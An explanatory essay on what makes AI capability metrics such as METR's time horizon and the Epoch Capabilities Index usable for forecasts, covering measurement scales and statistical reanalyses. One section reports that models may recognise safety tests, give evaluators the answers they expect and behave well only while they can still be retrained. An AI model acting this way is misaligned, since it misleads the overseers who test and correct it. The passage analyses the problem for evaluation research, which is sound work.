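# What makes an AI capability metric extrapolable over time

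## The time horizon, situational awareness and trend forecasts

An AI capability metric is a number that measures how well an AI system performs some kind of work. Most come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and most are used to compare models released at about the same time. A metric is extrapolable if its past values, plotted against the models' release dates, support a forecast about future models. The best-known metric that forecasters extrapolate is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take to do it, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

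People who test AI models for safety would like similar forecasts for other abilities, such as situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. To judge whether a measure of situational awareness could support a forecast, we need to understand why the time horizon can, which requires looking closely at how METR computes it.

### Why percentage scores make poor forecasts

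Benchmark results are usually reported as the percentage of tasks solved. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explains that models typically do badly on a new benchmark, then improve until they score 100% or as high as errors in the test allow. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that most strong models score near the maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them. Tasks within a benchmark also tend to be similar in difficulty, so a single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress. Describing the whole period since 2017 therefore required using judgement to compare easy old benchmarks with hard new ones.

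Suppose a model scores 60% today and its predecessor scored 40% a year ago. A straight line through the two points gives 80% next year, 100% the year after, and impossible scores above 100% from then on. A curve that stays below 100% avoids this problem, but its forecast for two years out is "close to 100%" whether the future model is slightly better than today's or vastly better. The score also doesn't show what a model at 60% can do outside the test.

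### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. Sixty-six are single steps that take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One nine-minute HCAST task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to rewrite a financial program to run about 30 times faster. The last seven are eight-hour research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark.

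The researchers then timed professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. Rein said in the interview with AXRP that they chose the geometric mean so that people who take far longer than others would not dominate the result. For 21 tasks the researchers had no usable timings and estimated the length themselves.

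Each model then attempted each task about eight times using a scaffold, which is a program that lets it run commands and read their output. The researchers scored each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, they set a threshold that represented human performance.

For each model separately, they then fitted a success curve: the probability that the model completes a task, as a function of the task's human time. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that stays between 0 and 1. The simplest way to write it uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Log-odds are 0 at a success rate of 50% and about 1.39 at 80%, where successes outnumber failures four to one. The formula is

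log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(t)

where t is the human time in minutes. The number a is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task, since log₂(1) is 0. The number b is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

Take an invented model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6. Its log-odds reach 0 where log₂(t) = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7, and 2⁷ is 128, so its 50% time horizon is 128 minutes. For the 80% horizon the log-odds must equal 1.39, which gives log₂(t) = (4.2 − 1.39) / 0.6 ≈ 4.69 and a horizon of about 26 minutes. Other points on the same curve follow in the same way:

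| Human time | log₂(t) | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 4.2 | 99% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 1,024 minutes (17 hours) | 10 | −1.8 | 14% |

METR writes the same curve with the 50% horizon, h, as one of its two parameters. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success probability p as h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where β is the slope for natural logarithms. In the invented example, β is 0.6 / ln 2, or about 0.87, and the formula gives the same 26 minutes. The choice of a logistic curve is debatable, and METR's own alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

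The gap between 128 and 26 minutes is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They could not confidently measure horizons at much higher success rates, because measuring a 95% or 99% horizon requires a very large set of tasks with almost no faulty ones.

The method borrows from item-response theory, a family of statistical models for analysing human tests. Analysts using these models estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues instead based difficulty on how long humans took to complete each task. They then had to fit only the parameters for each AI model, so one model's horizon does not depend on which other models were tested.

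The curve also quantifies the problem with percentage scores. If every task in a benchmark takes a person 30 minutes and b stays at 0.6, a model with a one-minute horizon scores 5%, one with a 30-minute horizon scores 50%, and one with a 15-hour horizon scores 95%. Doubling the horizon twice more, to 60 hours, adds little more than three points, a gain that a few faulty tasks could hide.

### From horizons to a doubling time

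The last step is to plot each model's 50% horizon against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic axis. On such an axis steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time, the calendar time in which the horizon doubles. For two points the computation is

doubling time = elapsed time / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

If the time horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, it has doubled four times (log₂(16) = 4), so the doubling time is four months. With more than two models, a regression of the logarithm of the horizon on release date uses all of them, so one unusually strong or weak model at either end doesn't determine the estimate by itself.

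In the revised version of their paper, which includes OpenAI's o3, Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to 12 leading models released from 2019 to 2025. The horizons ran from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, between eleven and twelve doublings. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For 80% horizons it was 204 days, so the choice of success rate changed the line's level but hardly its slope. The horizon has since grown to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's March note. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November such capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

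The forecast time to reach a target horizon is the number of doublings from the present horizon multiplied by the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues chose a target of one working month, or 167 hours. That is about 3.4 doublings from a 16-hour horizon, which would take between 13 and 14 months at four months per doubling.

Errors in the slope change such a forecast far more than errors in the level. The paper illustrates this with o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month is eight doublings above that, so at 218 days per doubling, the forecast date is 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by one doubling, or 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by 4.8 years. The slope is also better measured than the level, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If those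 tasks happen to be easy for their length, every horizon comes out too high together and the slope barely changes.

### What the horizon does not mean

The hours in a time horizon are human hours and describe the difficulty of the task. Many readers mistakenly take a two-hour horizon to mean that the model can work alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its measurements, reports that AI agents work at several times the speed of people on the tasks they complete. Repeating a task does not make it longer either. By METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, similarly treats a school test of a hundred questions as a hundred tasks of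 thirty seconds each.

The 50% success rate averages over tasks a model always solves, tasks it always fails, and tasks it solves on only some attempts. In METR's example, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager therefore cannot safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, as METR (2026) points out in a January note on the measure's limitations.

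A horizon also doesn't measure what share of all jobs AI can do. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons for other kinds of work can be very different. For operating a computer by sight, they are 40 to 100 times shorter, according to the January note. METR's tasks are also self-contained and can be scored by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. The human times are those of newcomers. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real issues from METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR's chart does not measure whether AI can replace whole departments, but The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that company executives have changed strategy on the thought that it might.

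### Situational awareness and evaluation awareness

In *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra (2023) describes a model with situational awareness as one that understands how its developers train it and what the people who grade its answers want, and that can use this understanding to score better. This goes beyond being able to state that it is an AI. Models at the time had some of the relevant skills only patchily. For example, a model asked for code that would call it through OpenAI's API could write a coherent program but did not reliably know how to direct the call to itself. Cotra expected such skills to develop gradually, with no sharp line between models that have situational awareness and models that lack it. Cotra conceded that the concept was vague and would probably break down into several narrower measurements.

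Situational awareness matters to evaluators because it makes good test results ambiguous. A model that pursues its own goal and knows that people can still retrain it has a reason to behave well until they no longer can. Cotra illustrates this with a hypothetical trend. Suppose that a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs tens of thousands of training examples to pass a safety test, a model with 100 billion needs a thousand, and a model with 10 trillion needs three. Extrapolating this trend suggests that even larger models would pass with no safety training. But the curve would look the same whether larger models were more inclined to be safe or quicker to work out what the graders want to see.

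Evaluation awareness, a part of situational awareness, is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The clue can be as mundane as a simulated tool that gives inconsistent responses. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that notices may give the answers its evaluators expect, which makes the test weaker evidence of how it will treat real users. Developers can also monitor models in real use,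 but that safeguard is weakening too. The same AISI report found, in pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor had weakened.

Evaluators could use a forecast of evaluation awareness to estimate how long a given kind of test will remain informative. But the share of cases in which a model notices it is being tested is a percentage, like an ordinary benchmark score.

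### Four properties of the time horizon

The time horizon is used in forecasting because of four properties. First, it is anchored in human time, which gives a score such as "two hours" a meaning outside the test. Second, it has headroom, meaning that some tasks are too hard for the best current models, so a better model can still score higher. Third, its success curves are smooth, with the probability of success falling gradually as tasks get longer, so the 50% point is well defined. Fourth, it has a fitted doubling time, a single growth rate that summarises the horizons of successive models and is used to extend the trend to later dates.

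## Measurement scales and what a growth rate requires

A doubling time is meaningful only if it makes sense to say "twice as much" of the quantity being measured. Task length in minutes meets this condition, but the ability inferred from it may not. Psychologists have argued for most of a century about whether human mental abilities can be measured on such a scale.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

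In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report eight years later. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, traced the disagreement to the word "measurement", which covers several different procedures. Stevens distinguished them by how much all the numbers on a scale can be changed at once while the scale still serves its purpose.

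An ordinal scale records only order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest). Squaring all the numbers would preserve the order but change the relative sizes of the gaps, so the gap between 3 and 4 can't be compared with the gap between 8 and 9.

On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero point is set by convention. Multiplying every value by a positive constant and adding another constant loses no information. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does this. The steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are equal, and in Fahrenheit both are 18 degrees. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, and 68 is not twice 50.

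A ratio scale has a true zero and can be rescaled only by multiplying every value by a positive constant, as when converting feet to inches. Doubling is meaningful only on a ratio scale, because adding a constant to every value changes the ratios between them.

Stevens observed that calendar dates form an interval scale, while periods of time form a ratio scale. A time horizon is measured in human time, which is a period, so a horizon that goes from one hour to two has doubled in any unit. The model's ability has not necessarily doubled. The length of a thermometer's mercury column is also on a ratio scale, but when it grows from 5 to 10 centimetres, the temperature has not doubled. Unless we know how length and temperature are related, we can conclude only that the temperature has risen.

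Stevens classified intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. He did not want to forbid psychologists from averaging scores on them, since this often led to useful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

### One record, several growth curves

Suppose that the best models of four successive years score 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% on a test. The same results can be written in several ways:

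| Year | Score | Error rate | Questions per error | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 5 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 10 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 20 | 2.94 |

These columns all contain the same information, but they give different impressions of progress. The score rises by 20 points, then 10, then 5, which looks like progress is running out. The error rate halves every year, which looks steady, while the number of questions per error doubles every year, which looks explosive.

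*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a case of this confusion in chess AI. Researchers usually rate chess programs in Elo points, which they calculate from wins and losses. Some papers conclude from these ratings that chess AI, unlike AI in some other fields, improves only linearly. A different measure of the same games would show exponential growth, and there is little agreement about which measure is the natural one.

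### What a forecast needs

A model that makes fewer than one error in 100 questions has a score above 99%, an error rate below 1% and more than 100 questions per error, so all three measures cross their thresholds on the same date. In general, if m(t) is the metric at time t, m* is the threshold and g is any increasing function, then m(t) ≥ m* exactly when g(m(t)) ≥ g(m*). The transformations that an ordinal scale allows therefore don't change the crossing date.

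To predict that date, a forecaster needs not only an ordering but also a scale on which past progress is regular enough to extend. The error rate is one such scale. It has to fall from 5% to 1%, which takes log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 halvings, or 2.3 years at one halving per year. A straight line through the log-odds gives 1.9 years. For a threshold of one error in 10,000 questions, the two methods give 9.0 and 7.4 years. Both scales fit the past tolerably, but their forecasts differ more the further ahead the threshold lies. A scale is suitable for forecasting if the trend keeps its shape on it, even if it isn't the "true" scale of ability.

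The metric must also be able to measure performance beyond today's level, which a nearly saturated test cannot do. The threshold must be meaningful to the person asking. An error rate of one in 100 questions may determine whether a firm still needs a human checker, but a score of 170 on an abstract index can't inform a decision until someone connects it to an outcome.

Claims about the shape of progress require an interval scale. A claim that progress is accelerating, for example, compares the gains of successive periods, and the comparison fails if a point represents a larger difference in ability in one part of the scale than in another. A claim of exponential growth has the same requirement if it means that gains increase by a constant factor. A claim that the ability itself doubles also requires a true zero. On an ordinal scale, stretching parts of the axis can make any steadily rising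 record look linear, explosive or slowing.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold based on how fast AI is improving, measured by the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The reasoning is that faster progress may call for extra safety measures whatever its cause. The threshold works as intended only if a one-point gain on the index represents the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2023.

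The claim that a quantity will reach infinity at a finite date is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If the quantity reaches infinity, its logarithm does so on the same date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that, for sufficiently similar measures, the choice between them does not affect whether growth ends in such a singularity.

### The argument that AI capability has no good axis

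According to a sceptical argument from 2026, no existing measure puts AI capability on an interval scale. To do that, a test's score would have to track very closely both what the test measures and the ability people care about. Weaker relationships are enough for a ranking. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better.

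A benchmark score of zero rarely means that a model has no ability, and a score of 100% rarely means mastery. The value of a percentage point also depends on what the system is used for. A system that lands aircraft is worthless until it almost never fails, while a system that proposes new drugs is valuable even if most of its proposals fail.

Elo ratings do better, because they have a definite meaning in terms of winning. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then, counting a draw as half a win,

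probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 400-point Elo lead gives odds of ten to one, whether the ratings are 1,200 and 1,600 or 2,400 and 2,800. Elo points are therefore an interval scale of log-odds, and 10^(R/400) is a ratio scale of winning strength. This is why the same progress in chess can be described as a steady gain in points or as exponential growth in strength. The scale is nearly enough for games like chess, where being good mostly means winning, but most work is not a contest. If one model beats another in 999 coding contests out of 1,000, its odds of winning are about a thousand to one, but it does not write software a thousand times better.

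### Item-response theory and the Rasch model

Elo's arithmetic also works when the opponent is a question. In the 1950s the Danish statistician Georg Rasch proposed a model of test results in which each person has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty d, and

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − d

A person with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. The formula that gives these chances is the same as the Elo formula except for the size of the unit, with a correct answer counted as a win for the person and a wrong answer as a win for the question.

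The model has a property that Rasch called specific objectivity. If two people have abilities θ₁ and θ₂, the difference between their log-odds on any question of difficulty d is (θ₁ − d) − (θ₂ − d) = θ₁ − θ₂. The difficulty cancels, so an easy test and a hard one should give the same difference between the two people, apart from chance. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, so the zero is arbitrary. Differences have a fixed meaning in log-odds, so the scale is an interval scale if real answers follow the model.

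Often they don't. Some questions separate strong from weak test-takers sharply, while others, perhaps because people can guess the answer, hardly separate them at all. Item-response theory, the wider family to which the Rasch model belongs, handles this with a slope α for each question:

log-odds of a correct answer = α(θ − d)

Fitting a separate slope for each question improves the fit, but one unit of ability then changes the log-odds of success by a different amount on each question. METR's success curve has a similar form. Ability is the logarithm of the model's time horizon, and difficulty is the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but METR fits a slope for each model instead of each task.

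*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a capability score from item-response theory as a hypothetical example of an interval scale. In the measurement theory it draws on, differences between scores are meaningful only if the observations satisfy certain conditions, such as consistent ordering across repeated tests, however well the model fits the data.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

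*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula with a slope to join separate benchmarks into one long scale. It treats each benchmark as a single question and a model's percentage score as the probability of a correct answer. The fit used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. It did not use release dates or computing power. The research group Epoch AI now publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built from 41 benchmarks.

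Models that have taken more than one benchmark make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose a model scores 90% on benchmark A and 30% on benchmark B, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The log-odds of these scores are 2.2 and −0.85, so B is about three units harder than A. If another model took only B and scored 50%, its ability equals B's difficulty, which is about three units above A's, so its predicted score on A is about 95%.

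The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which puts GPT-4 at about 126. GPT-5 is 66% above GPT-4 on the first scale and 19% above it on the second. Neither percentage is meaningful, because both depend on where the zero was placed.

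According to Epoch AI, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 of the original units a year. When they refitted the scale 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks, 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend does not depend on a few particular tests.

Which gains in score count as equal depends on the assumed curve. On an S-shaped logistic curve with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% and going from 88% to 95% are both gains of one unit. If the score instead rose in a straight line between 0% and 100%, the first gain would be more than three times the second. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line of this kind fitted the scores as well as the S-curve did, accounting for 87% of their variation against the S-curve's 86%. The data therefore do not show which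 intervals are equal. Early thermometry had the same difficulty, because mercury and other fluids expand unevenly relative to one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Ernst Mach argued that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until people agree on a standard one.

The choice of curve probably affects the spacing between individual models more than the overall trend. Benchmark design is a greater concern, because designers build tests to distinguish the best current models. Since 2024, many new tests have covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where models that write out their reasoning do well. If these tests separate such models more sharply than older tests separated earlier models, the index could rise faster without any change in the pace of progress. The fitted slopes are meant to account for these differences, but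 they do so correctly only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape.

Ho and colleagues found a break in the index in April 2024, after which its slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI reports that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The acceleration may well be real, but the method Ho and colleagues used is not strong evidence for it, because it detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems if both measures are biased towards the tasks that reasoning models do best.

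### Prediction loss and human time

A language model's loss also has a true zero. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, a loss of 2 means that the correct word typically had a probability of one quarter, and a loss of 1 means one half. Researchers can predict how loss falls with more computing power, but halving it doesn't double what a model can do. Similarly, a learner whose vocabulary grows from 1,000 to 2,000 words gains far more ability than an adult whose vocabulary grows from 40,000 to 41,000.

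The time horizon raises this problem because it measures tasks by how long they take people. A beginner needs a week of practice to play a page that a concert pianist can play at first sight. The beginner takes hundreds of times as long, but that ratio is a poor measure of how much better the pianist is. If the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder, a steady gain in a model's ability would appear as exponential growth in its horizon.

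The horizon grew from 110 minutes for o3 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released ten months later. If ability is proportional to the horizon in hours, those ten months brought more than five times as much progress as all of AI's history up to o3. On a logarithmic scale, they brought 2.7 doublings, compared with 11 to 12 from GPT-2 to o3. Most people would find the logarithmic description more natural, but that doesn't make the logarithm an interval scale of ability. Statistical work on METR's tasks suggests that difficulty does not rise quite linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take.

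An employer might still prefer to measure the horizon in hours, because wages are paid by time. A task that takes twice as long is worth roughly twice as much, so the horizon reflects what the labor would cost. The link is loose, though, because a model that can complete an eight-hour test task cannot necessarily do a day's work.

### What the argument does to forecast dates

The sceptical argument holds for claims about the size of improvements. Nobody has the scale needed to show that AI is twice as capable as last year, or that capability itself is accelerating. A safety threshold based on the speed of progress has the same weakness.

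A forecast that the time horizon will reach 167 hours by a certain date does not depend on how ability is scaled. The forecast is about task length, which has a true zero and equal units. The horizon would pass 167 hours on the same day whether true ability were the logarithm of the horizon or its square root.

The argument can still weaken such a forecast by casting doubt on whether the trend is regular. Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, or 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 27 months if it doubles every seven. A forecaster who thinks models really began to improve faster in 2024 will use the shorter doubling time. If the change instead came from a shift to tasks that distinguish models more sharply, the shorter doubling time may still hold for other tasks of the same kind, but the forecaster has less reason to expect it to hold for the much longer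 tasks on which the forecast depends.

A threshold is also harder to interpret on the ECI than on the time horizon scale. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a capability of about 4.4 units in October 2028. To interpret this number, they converted it to a time horizon of 17 weeks of 168 hours each, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion relies on a correlation in past models, which may be changing. When the index was launched, Epoch AI estimated that one doubling of the horizon corresponded to roughly 5 points. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 147 to 155 in Epoch AI's data, or about 3 points per doubling. METR's estimates for long horizons are imprecise, so two models can't establish whether the relationship has changed, but a forecast date on one scale can't be safely converted into a date on the other.

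### The Lexile scale and outside anchors

The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models that took it. Educational researchers found a way to avoid this dependence on test takers' scores for reading. *Theory-based metrological traceability in education* recounts how, by the 1970s, they had fitted Rasch models to large sets of reading tests. They also learned to predict the difficulty of items on a vocabulary test and a memory test, which encouraged them to look for a theory of what makes a text hard to read.

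The Lexile scale came out of this work. It rates a text's difficulty by the complexity of its vocabulary and sentences, so a new book can be scored before anyone is tested on it. Readers get scores on the same scale by answering questions about passages of known difficulty. *Students’ reading comprehension level and reading demands in teacher education programs* describes a Spanish version in which students read 40 passages on a computer, and their results show how well their reading ability fits the texts their courses require.

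Because the difficulty comes from the text, researchers can test the scale by experiment. The Rasch formula implies that if a reader improves by 100 points and the text becomes 100 points harder, comprehension stays the same. *Causal Rasch models* argues that algebra alone cannot establish this. Researchers must change the reader's ability or the text, predict the number of correct answers, and compare the prediction with the result. Successful predictions are evidence for equal intervals that a good fit to existing scores does not provide. Even then, the intervals are equal only in terms of comprehension, and 100 points may matter more to a child learning to read than to a lawyer.

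METR's use of human time is an anchor in the same sense, but it is less complete than Lexile's because METR has no theory that derives the time from a task's features. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) considers a broader kind of anchor, reference points in human performance that would define a scale for ability as the freezing and boiling points of water do for temperature. Choosing the people is difficult because even large international school tests under-represent the variety of the world's population. Another objection, which applies to any anchor based on human performance, is that difficulty may work very differently in people and in AI, so that tasks that are hard for one are easy for the other.

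## Statistical reanalyses of the time-horizon data

METR publishes its task results and analysis code, so outside statisticians can fit other models to the same data. Their work tests two assumptions behind the time horizon. One is that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The other is that the recorded human times are accurate.

### Letting difficulty curve

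Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that every doubling counts equally and refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. The tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks.

Their spline model puts a flexible function where METR has a straight line:

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂(t))

Here α is the AI model's ability, β is a slope shared by all AI models, and f converts the human time t into a difficulty. The function f is a monotone spline, a chain of smoothly joined polynomial pieces that never turns downwards. Difficulty can rise steeply over some task lengths and stay flat over others, but it cannot fall on average as tasks get longer. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to METR's, with one slope for all AI models.

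Tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty, which the spline model ignores. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model gives each task its own difficulty θ:

θ = f(log₂(t)) + family effect + task effect

log-odds of success = α − β · θ

The task and family effects average zero and allow a task, or a whole family, to be harder or easier than its length suggests. The result is a Rasch model in which human time and family explain part of each task's difficulty. It also allows repeated runs of one AI model on the same task to resemble each other. Nguyen and Fithian get a success curve by averaging the predicted success rate over the whole spread of difficulties at each length, so the curve gives the chance of success on a new task from a new family.

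A more flexible model nearly always fits its own training data better, so they compared the models on tasks not used for fitting. They divided the task families into five groups, fitted each model to four, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this for every group. Keeping each family in a single group prevents a model from scoring well because it was fitted to near-copies of the test tasks.

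Four scores measure how well the predictions match the outcomes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. A prediction of 90% scores 0.01 if the AI model succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The other two scores test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer task. Suppose an AI model's true success rate on tasks of a certain length is 70%. The average penalty per run is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 if the horizon is above that length and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 if it is below. The lower horizon correctly gets the smaller penalty, because the model solves fewer than 80% of these tasks.

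The four scores, each calculated with three ways of weighting tasks and families, gave 12 comparisons. Both new statistical models beat the straight-line model on all 12, and the straight-line model had already beaten METR's original regression on 11. The evidence comes from pooling results across AI models, since the difference for most individual AI models is too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement is concentrated in AI models of the GPT-4 era, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the three success curves are nearly the same.

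### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted function f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to linear elsewhere, so a 30-minute task in METR's collection is on average barely more difficult for an AI model than a 2-minute one.

The same proportional growth in horizon can reflect different gains in ability. In a hypothetical example, difficulty rises by 0.3 log-odds in total as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, and by 0.6 for every doubling after that. An AI model whose 50% horizon grows from 2 to 30 minutes has gained 0.3 log-odds in ability, which raises its chance of success on a given task from 50% to 57%. A model whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 7.5 hours, also a 15-fold increase, has gained 2.3 log-odds, which raises a 50% chance to 91%.

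Equal multiples of the horizon therefore do not always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian compare going from 3 to 30 minutes with going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, but the first is much easier. In measurement theory terms, the logarithm of the horizon is close to an interval scale of ability over most of its range, except between 2 and 30 minutes.

The exception has little effect on comparisons among recent AI models, because f is nearly straight from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 to the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. It is a problem when comparing the doublings in that range with earlier ones, when the horizons of leading AI models were passing through the flat stretch.

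Other fits to METR's tasks support the straight line as an overall description. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from AI results and compared it with human time. The logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) likewise found little curvature, but a wide spread in difficulty among tasks of equal length. A good overall fit can easily hide a local flat stretch. METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, nearly 17 doublings, and the range from 2 to 30 minutes covers fewer than four of them.

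The flat stretch matters more when the line is used to estimate human time from difficulty. *BRIDGE* uses its line this way for tasks that nobody has timed, including those in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Where difficulty barely changes with time, a task of a given difficulty could take a person 2 minutes or 30.

The data include no tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why longer tasks should stay on the line, and they describe a possible future where the curve changes shape after one day, which a straight-line model would not reveal. Horizons would rise sharply with little gain in ability if the curve flattened, and would stall while ability kept growing if it steepened.

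### What a 50% success rate describes

METR runs each AI model several times on each task. If the runs were independent and succeeded at the rates the straight-line model predicts, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% are.

The expected figure is as high as 60% because many tasks are far from an AI model's horizon. Eight independent runs all succeed 92% of the time on a task with a 99% success rate, but they all agree only 0.8% of the time (2 × 0.5⁸) when the success rate is 50%. Actual runs on tasks near the horizon agree much more often. For example, GPT-5's runs all agreed on about two thirds of these tasks.

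A 50% success rate at a given task length mostly reflects uncertainty about which tasks of that length the AI model can solve. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. A firm that wants to automate one recurring task learns more from a few trials on that task than from the model's time horizon.

Runs on the same task tend to agree, so they also provide less information than independent runs would. If their results had a correlation of 0.7 (an invented value), eight runs would be worth 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.7), or about 1.4 independent ones. The item-response model therefore gives repeated runs less weight. METR needs more tasks to measure a horizon more precisely, because extra runs on the same tasks add little.

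An AI model often succeeds on all of its attempts at a given task or on none of them. The success curve still falls gradually with task length because tasks of similar length differ in difficulty, and the share that the model can solve shrinks as tasks get longer. The curve's smoothness therefore depends on the collection of tasks as well as on the model.

### Ability scores without minutes

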